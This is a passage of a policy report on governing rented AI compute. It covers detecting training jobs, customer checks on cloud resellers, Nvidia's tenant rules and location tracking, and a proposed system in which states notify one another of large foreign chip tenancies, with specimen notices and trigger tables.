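Frontier training tends to be recognisable because thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular ways, while little traffic goes to the outside internet. In one experiment cited by *Governing Through the Cloud*, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs sorted them into ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Other researchers reached similar accuracy for different kinds of computing work, in some cases from power draw alone.

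The result may not hold in a commercial data center, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with fairly standard software and few kinds of hardware. At an error rate of 5 per cent, an operator that classified 1,000 large jobs a month would get about 50 wrong, which would be a serious problem if every error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work, and that its accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers.

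Technical records can be more useful for testing a reseller's claims about its customers. Suppose the Singapore reseller claimed to have 100 unrelated customers with 160 chips each. If the operator's network records showed all 16,000 chips exchanging data at every training step, the claim would almost certainly be false, because unrelated customers have no reason to pool their results. The operator could discover this without reading any of the data. The test is weaker for a customer that runs many separate copies of a finished model, since the copies do not need to communicate.

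Some newer chips have a protected area that could let customers prove facts about a job, such as which dataset they used, without revealing anything else. Developers had not fully tested this in commercial use when *Governing Through the Cloud* appeared in 2024. Proof of what the chips did also wouldn't identify the user, so an investigator still needs contracts, payments and company records.

### Customer checks and their limits

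Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes customer checks modeled on those in banking. Providers would identify the directors, senior managers and beneficial owners of any customer above a compute threshold, and check the details against government registers. They would also ask what the compute was for, watch for changes in use, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argue that large customers could easily supply these details because they have already given much of the same information to their banks.

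Their list of possible requirements also includes investigating "sublessors" where relevant. This would have to be a central part of any check on a reseller, because knowing who runs and owns the reseller reveals little about who uses the chips. The warning signs they suggest go beyond ownership and include unclear sources of money and large data flows to a country of concern. In Megaspeed's case, asking about funding might well have revealed more than a list of shareholders.

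Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers would struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose, that shell companies could hide who owns the customer, and that regulators would know less about the technology than the companies they supervised. They also warn that a scheme without penalties may achieve little. Starting in 1972, American banks had to report certain transactions, but regulators did not enforce the requirement until 1985, and few banks complied before then. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led banks to file far more reports and more customers to evade reporting.

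Banking also shows how expensive such checks can become. Financial institutions spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. Checks on compute should cost far less if they apply only to large tenancies, but requiring every marketplace to investigate every user would eliminate most of that saving.

*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a provider and a developer with close financial ties may both gain from a false report, a problem that customer checks alone cannot solve. It recommends outside scrutiny of such providers and suggests protecting or rewarding employees who report violations. The warning mainly concerns large technology companies and their partners, but a small reseller that earns most of its revenue from one tenant has a similar incentive.

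Later proposals focus on checking providers' records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators inspect customer files, usage logs and system configurations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total compute to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year, with billing and usage records as evidence.

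Reports twice a year would come too late for the tenancy in state H, and they would cover only the first customer unless resellers also had to file them. The operator's report would show a Singapore company using an enormous amount of compute, which is a good reason to investigate, but it would not identify the end user.

### Nvidia's private rules

Nvidia's limit on renting to Chinese companies is a private control on who can be a tenant. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia's cloud partners must sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's sales and regional teams gave the instruction verbally to partners around the world, and it applies only to new contracts. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* reports that five people described the policy to the Financial Times and that Nvidia neither confirmed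 nor denied it.

A supplier can introduce such a rule much faster than a legislature can, but without a published text, it is unclear how the rule treats resellers. Suppose a neocloud with 20,000 chips rents 9,800 to Chinese companies and 10,200 to a Singapore reseller. If the reseller counts as non-Chinese, the neocloud complies with the rule even if all of the reseller's customers are Chinese.

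The rule could also reduce the supply of rented compute. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. Nvidia had already cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half, which encouraged more Chinese companies to rent. The first of these private restrictions may therefore have increased the renting that the second was meant to limit.

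Nvidia's other tool, Fleet Intelligence, is software that customers install to monitor their chips. It can estimate a chip's location from the chip's own data and network delays. Nvidia first required it of Southeast Asian companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November the company announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* adds that the location data will be available for American government audits.

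Location tracking addresses a real problem. Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center, and the manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that the servers had originally gone to a Malaysian customer it did not name. But the tracking tool covers only a little over 100,000 chips so far. Even if they were all B300s, they would have less than 2 per cent of the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that refuse to install the tool, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

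Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that the tool also does not detect a change of tenant, since the server stays in the same room. Nvidia says it is separately applying the American remote-access rule worldwide. That rule does require asking about customers.

Private controls can leave the host state poorly informed. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A government that relies on a foreign manufacturer to learn who imports chips into its territory could lose that information if the manufacturer changed its policy.

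### Following the chips down the chain

Host states could require every contract for a large amount of compute to make the customer identify anyone it rents to and put these same requirements in its own contracts. This would reach resellers in countries outside an agreement, because the operator could shut off a reseller that broke its contract. However, resellers would be reluctant to give operators their customer lists, since an operator could use them to win those customers. A reseller could instead report its customers to the host government and receive a reference number for the operator to check.

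A ban on unreported sub-leasing would support those duties. Inspectors would only have to prove that an undisclosed company was using the chips, which is easier than proving what it used them for. The ban would mainly burden marketplaces. In 2024 io.net promised customers a cluster in less than 90 seconds, which is too little time to investigate a company's owners. The ban should therefore apply only above a threshold, and customers with the same parent company should be counted together.

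Governments could also license large resellers, much as they license operators of critical infrastructure. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests this for compute providers generally, and proposes linking licences with access to advanced chips. A licence would let officials ask about owners, lenders and main customers before a company like Megaspeed acquired billions of dollars of hardware. But applications cost money and take time, which favours the largest cloud companies, and officials could approve a reseller just because its paperwork was in order. Megaspeed's partner status with Nvidia did not prevent doubts about its owners and customers.

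Auditors could compare the contracts in the chain, because the same chip-hours appear in each one. In the example, the operator would report renting 11.5 million chip-hours to the reseller in a 30-day month. The reseller would have to account for all of them, with 8.6 million going to the subsidiary from T's group and 2.9 million to the marketplace. If the reseller left out the subsidiary and claimed that 12,000 chips were idle, the operator's power records would contradict that claim.

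Such audits require skilled inspectors, and an auditor in state H may have no right to enter a reseller's office in Singapore. Random checks would cost less than examining every tenancy, and could concentrate on resellers that have grown suddenly or depend on one customer. Since the totals have to match, a reseller hiding a large tenant would have to invent other customers to take its place, with their own payments and owners.

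The end user can still stay hidden if the last tenant doesn't disclose whom it is working for. The subsidiary's parent is easy to find in its accounts, but an independent company could train a model for an undisclosed client, and its chip-hours, traffic and power draw would look the same. Because only the tenant and the client may know about the arrangement, Egan and Heim's proposal to pay employees who report violations at cloud companies could be extended to the staff of large tenants.

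## Should states have to notify one another of changes in tenancy?

States that agree to declare their AI chips should also notify one another of large foreign tenancies, because a chip register does not show who can train models on the chips. They should normally give notice shortly before the tenant gets access, and they need to name the tenant only to its home state. Notification would matter less if inspectors could reliably check what the chips were running, but they cannot yet.

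Nobody seems to have proposed such a duty in detail, and Koopmanschap and Barten's tables of measures in eight proposed AI agreements have no category for notices of a new tenant. This section therefore draws on arguments about related questions.

### Treating a large rental like a shipment

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes an article on chip transfers. The article would require 14 days' notice when a truckload of H100s moves from one building to another, but none when a Chinese tenant replaces a Japanese one on 16,000 H100s. If the notice is meant to tell other states who is gaining the ability to train large models, the change of tenant matters more.

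Notices would also keep declarations up to date, since a tenancy can begin and end between two quarterly chip registers. MIRI's commentary cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which states listed their largest warships and promised to tell one another when they replaced one.

Governments that don't know about changes in tenancy have to guess, and a cautious one may plan for the worst. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese rentals abroad ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which is wide enough to support very different policies. Notices would narrow such estimates for all sides, including China, which could learn how much compute American companies rent in Europe or Asia.

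### Keeping the details with the host state

Under a more modest proposal, each host state would collect tenants' details and share only totals with other states. Malaysia's planned disclosure law comes closest, since data centers would report to the Malaysian government. The host state has the most use for a tenant's name because it can inspect the building and order a shutdown. Other governments might need only a quarterly statement that, for example, companies from one state rent 40,000 H100s in another.

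This is nearly enough if states only want to compare their total computing power, because anyone could add T's rentals in every host state to the chips on T's own territory.

However, the 40,000 chips could be rented to one tenant or to forty. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a tenant with all of them could perform 10^26 operations in about 73 days, while a tenant with 1,000 chips would need eight years. Reporting the number of tenants in each size band would solve much of this problem. A total is also hard to check, because T cannot tell which tenancies H has counted. With individual notices, T could point to the one that is missing.

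### Inspecting what the chips run

Many proposals for AI agreements focus on what is being computed rather than who the customer is. Of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, seven include on-site inspectors and only two include customer checks. If an agreement bans training above a certain size, an inspector who can see every training run does not need to know who ordered it.

MIRI's draft would require a state to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the operations before any training run above 10^22 operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. Companies from states outside the agreement could still rent chips covered by it, because monitors would watch those chips too. The commentary mentions banning such rentals as a further option.

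This argument would be strong if the inspections worked. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses features built into the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

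Operators could report tenancies now from their contracts and bills, without waiting for on-chip metering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop that metering, plus another four years for enough of the new chips to spread.

The methods that depend on people also work better if inspectors know the tenant. An inspector in state H can interview the operator's technicians, but the engineers who designed the training run probably work in state T. Without the tenant's name, the inspector does not know whom to ask for.

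Inspections and notices also provide different information. If an inspector confirmed that a training run stayed within the limit and the tenant then downloaded the model, other states would know that the training was permitted, but not which country's company now held the weights. And if an early agreement required only declarations, inspectors would have no training limit to enforce.

### Relying on American controls

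The United States already makes foreign data centers apply for a licence before they start large rentals to Chinese companies. Supporters of unilateral controls can argue that licensing is better than notification, because Washington can refuse the licence and punish operators that ignore the rule. Washington also did not need China's agreement, and Tan notes that it can deploy such controls quickly.

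These arguments are good for a government that wants to deny compute to a rival, but weaker if the aim is for several governments to know who is using it. The applications go to Washington, and China learns nothing about American tenants in return. The controls also depend on foreign data centers continuing to want American chips. Tan adds that, according to the US Congress's audit office, enforcing the hardware controls was already straining BIS's resources.

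States could use both notification and export licensing, but the two systems might interfere with each other. Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents 16,000 chips to a Chinese company without the required American licence. An honest notice from Malaysia would give the United States evidence against the operator, so the operator would have a reason to hide the tenancy from Malaysia too. A treaty could forbid the use of notices in export-control cases, but the United States would be reluctant to ignore evidence that someone had broken its law.

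### How banks report foreign account holders

Governments already exchange confidential information about foreign customers on a large scale. The OECD's Common Reporting Standard, published in 2014 to fight tax evasion, relies on banks and other financial institutions to collect this information.

Suppose a resident of Germany opens a bank account in Singapore. The bank asks where she is resident for tax and checks her answer against the documents she provided. After the year ends, it reports her name, address, tax number, balance and investment income to Singapore's tax authority. Singapore sends the record to Germany by the following September, and Germany can compare it with her tax return. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank also has to identify the people who control it.

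Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including China, Malaysia and Singapore. In 2023, by the OECD's count, they exchanged data on about 134 million accounts worth almost €12 trillion.

The largest gap in the standard is the United States, which has not joined it. Under a 2010 law known as FATCA, the country makes foreign banks report American account holders or lose 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States, but it gives other governments less information than it gets. The economists Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated in 2020 that the standard had reduced cross-border deposits in tax havens by about 11.5 per cent, and found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States. If a large host state stayed out of an agreement on compute, tenants who wanted secrecy could move there.

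Customers can also buy residence in a low-tax country and give the bank that address, or put their money into property, which the standard does not cover. The equivalents for compute would be a sham headquarters and a cluster just below the threshold.

FATCA is a useful precedent for the November 2026 rule too. Other governments wanted the information the United States was demanding for itself, and the OECD based much of the common standard on FATCA agreements. American licence applications could likewise give operators practice in collecting the information a shared system would need.

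*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a similar exchange among allies. Cloud companies would report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would share some information with the United States. The approach used in banking seems better for a wider agreement because each company reports only to the government of the place where it operates, so a Malaysian operator, for example, would not have to report to the Chinese or US government.

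Germany wants to know about the Singapore account because it may be losing tax revenue. But T, the customer's home state, may not want to expose its own AI company, and could even have paid for the training. Sending a compute notice only to the home state would therefore not be enough.

### Secrets, paperwork and sovereignty

A competitor that learned of a 16,000-chip reservation starting in March could guess when the tenant's next model would appear. Leaving the tenant's name out of the notice would protect an American or Chinese developer fairly well, because both countries have several large ones. It would protect Mistral much less, since few other French companies would rent so many chips. Reporting capacity in broad ranges would help, but some tenants would still be identifiable.

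Confidential data can also leak. In 2019 a hacker copied the records of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, including some obtained through exchanges with other governments. A compute registry would be much smaller, but foreign intelligence services would have good reason to attack it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes an intergovernmental body for compute controls, modelled on the one that sets standards against money laundering. Such a body could test each state's security before that state received any names.

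The number of notices should be manageable. King's upper estimate leaves about 9 million H100-equivalents available to rent at the end of 2025. If customers had rented all of them in blocks of 758 H100s, the threshold in the American rule, there would have been fewer than 12,000 tenancies. Even if each had changed every quarter, governments would have sent fewer than 48,000 notices a year. The stock of chips has grown since, but the tax system handles thousands of times as many records.

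Host states may fear that other governments will choose their customers. MIRI's draft gives them some reason to worry, because its technical body must approve each chip transfer, and the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions. If the same procedure covered tenancies, either country could block a customer in Johor. Any rule requiring notification should state that a rental can go ahead without anybody's approval. The host would still have to pay for a registry, though it could charge large operators a fee.

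### Military customers and hostile uses of the data

Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that the openness needed to prove compliance can make a state less secure. A notice that gives an army's name and the address of its data center could help an enemy choose targets.

Most such work would probably fall outside the duty anyway, because governments usually run it on their own territory. If an army rented chips in an allied country, the notice could give the amount rented and the tenant's home state but describe the tenant only as a government body. The START I treaty of 1991 is a precedent for protecting locations, since it put the coordinates and site diagrams of strategic weapons in a classified agreement between the two sides.

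An unlimited exemption would be easy to abuse, because a state could label its leading AI company a military contractor. States could therefore limit how much computing capacity each may rent without naming the tenant to anyone but the host. Military planners might find even this limit too revealing, and would then have to keep sensitive work on computers in their own country.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments would use the notices against a rival's companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that competition between the United States and China gives states strong incentives to misuse any access they gain through oversight of cloud providers. American officials could use a notice of a Chinese tenancy to decide which operator to investigate, and Chinese officials could press a host state to stop serving an American developer.

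Tax agreements limit the use of exchanged data mainly to tax purposes. A similar rule for compute would stop a government from openly using a notice in court, but officials who had read it would still know where to look for other evidence. Withholding names and exact sites from third countries would reduce this risk. China would probably accept the remaining risk only if it received equally useful notices about American tenants.

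### A specimen notice

The following notice covers the earlier example, in which a company from state T rents 16,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a data center that an operator from state O runs in state H.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | Compute registry of state H |
| Date and type | 15 February 2027, new tenancy |
| Facility | Declared site H-03 |
| Amount | 16,000 H100s, or 253 million TPP |
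| Period of access | 1 March to 27 August 2027 (180 days) |
| Tenant's home state | T |
| Operator's home state | O |
| Tenant's identity | Name and ultimate parent, sent only to T; sealed code for other parties |

The other parties would see a site number that they could match with H's chip declaration. States worried about attacks on data centers could give the region instead. The notice would leave out the purpose of the work because the tenant could change it overnight and competitors would like to know it. H would keep the stated purpose in its own records.

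The sealed code would use a cryptographic commitment, a technique that Harack and colleagues recommend for proving what data a computation used. H's computer combines the tenant's name with a long random number and turns them into a short string of characters. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the name, and the random number stops a rival from testing likely company names until one matches. If a dispute arises later, H reveals the name and the number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. A different name would produce a different string, so H could not change its answer without being caught.

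The code proves that H has not changed the name since sending the notice, but not that the name was correct. Contracts, payments and company records would have to establish that.

### What should trigger a notice?

The host state would send a notice after any of the following events. Brief rentals could be exempt, and the host would not need to notify anyone about tenants from its own country.

| Event | Deadline |
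|---|---|
| A foreign group reserves more than 12 million TPP | 14 days before access, or by the start of access if the parties sign later |
| Its capacity rises by another 12 million TPP, or it extends the lease | Before the change |
| The tenant's ultimate parent changes | 7 days after the takeover |
| The tenant passes more than 12 million TPP to another group | Before that group gets access |
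| Several smaller contracts take a group above 12 million TPP | Before the contract that exceeds the threshold starts |
| A group below 12 million TPP uses 3.3 million H100-hours within a year | 7 days after it reaches the total |
| The tenancy ends early | 7 days after access ends |

The 16,000-chip reservation is the easy case because the operator negotiates the contract weeks ahead. The operator tells H's registry, which sends the specimen notice on 15 February. Other states can then ask T about the company's plans before training starts, and H does not have to delay the customer.

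In **the takeover**, the tenant's owner changes while the chips and the contract stay the same. If a company from state U buys the tenant on day 60, it gains control of the remaining 120 days, or 46 million chip-hours, and any version of the model the tenant has already saved. The operator may learn of the purchase only from the news, so its contract should require the tenant to report a change of parent company. H would then notify all parties that the home state had changed from T to U, and send the new parent's name to U. If the buyer was also from T, H would only update the parent's name, which is confidential.

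Requiring notice before a takeover would be a mistake, because it could reveal a secret deal and move share prices. Waiting until seven days after completion does little harm in comparison.

The ten contracts of 1,000 chips are the hardest case. Each contract comes to 15.8 million TPP, which is large enough to report. But if the tenant signs them through ten Singapore resellers, the operators may report ten Singapore customers. The notices would then be useless unless the resellers had to identify their own customers.

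If states must notify one another of changes in tenancy and all the chips are in H, H's registry can combine the contracts into one tenancy of 10,000 chips. If the chips are in ten countries, T receives ten notices naming the same company and can add them up. Other states see ten rentals from T but cannot tell that they belong to one tenant, because each sealed code uses a different random number. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that rival states would build and inspect together, where software could process secrets and release only the result. Such a center could compare the names and report that a single tenant had 10,000 chips.

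A tenant that knew the threshold could avoid it by splitting its rental into fifteen contracts of 700 chips, each in a different country, so that no contract exceeded 12 million TPP. Host states could catch this by exchanging records of smaller rentals too, but that would make sense only once the system for large tenancies worked.

### Before, after or in totals?

The next table compares three reporting schedules, assuming that the tenancy starts on 1 March and that host states send quarterly totals 30 days after each quarter ends.

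| Event | 14 days before | 7 days after | Quarterly totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000-chip reservation | Other states learn before any training | The tenant may have performed 3.8 × 10^24 operations | They learn on day 60, after up to 3.3 × 10^25 operations |
| Takeover | Could leak the deal | Works if the tenant reports it | T's total falls and U's rises, without an explanation |
| Ten contracts through resellers | Ten early notices, if resellers name the tenant | Ten late notices, on the same condition | 10,000 chips in T's totals, on the same condition |

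An annual exchange like the one for bank accounts would be far too slow. Other states would hear about this tenancy in September 2028, 13 months after it ended.

Advance notice is best for planned reservations, and notice after the fact is best for takeovers and unexpected growth. States can check both kinds of notice against quarterly totals of chip-hours.

### Comparing reports from both ends

Tenants' home states should report too. T would require its companies to declare large rentals abroad, and each host state would report tenants from T. An auditor should notice if a company left a large rental out of its accounts, since the 16,000 H100s would cost about $194 million for 180 days at the August price of $2.80 per chip-hour.

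Suppose T's companies have four groups of rentals:

| Rental | Host's report on T | T's own report | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 chips in state H | 16,000 | 16,000 | None |
| 10,000 chips in state J, through resellers | 0 | 10,000 | J asks the resellers for their customers' names |
| 5,000 chips in state K | 5,000 | 0 | T questions its company, and other states may question T |
| 3,000 chips in state L | 0 | 0 | No mismatch to investigate |

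Trade statistics already work this way, as the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments showed. Some mismatches would be innocent, as they are in trade figures. H might count reserved chips while T counted active ones, or the two governments might disagree about a joint venture's home state. If both governments used the same units and dates, they would avoid many of these mismatches before anyone made an accusation.

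Two reports are not much use if both governments want to hide the same tenancy, as with the 3,000 chips in L. The operator's home state could supply a third report. If L had declared the chips, inspectors could also ask why they were running without a declared user. Harack and colleagues expect states to check one another's declarations against their own intelligence as well. If L had never declared the chips and the operator was a local company, intelligence or a whistleblower might be the only way to find them.
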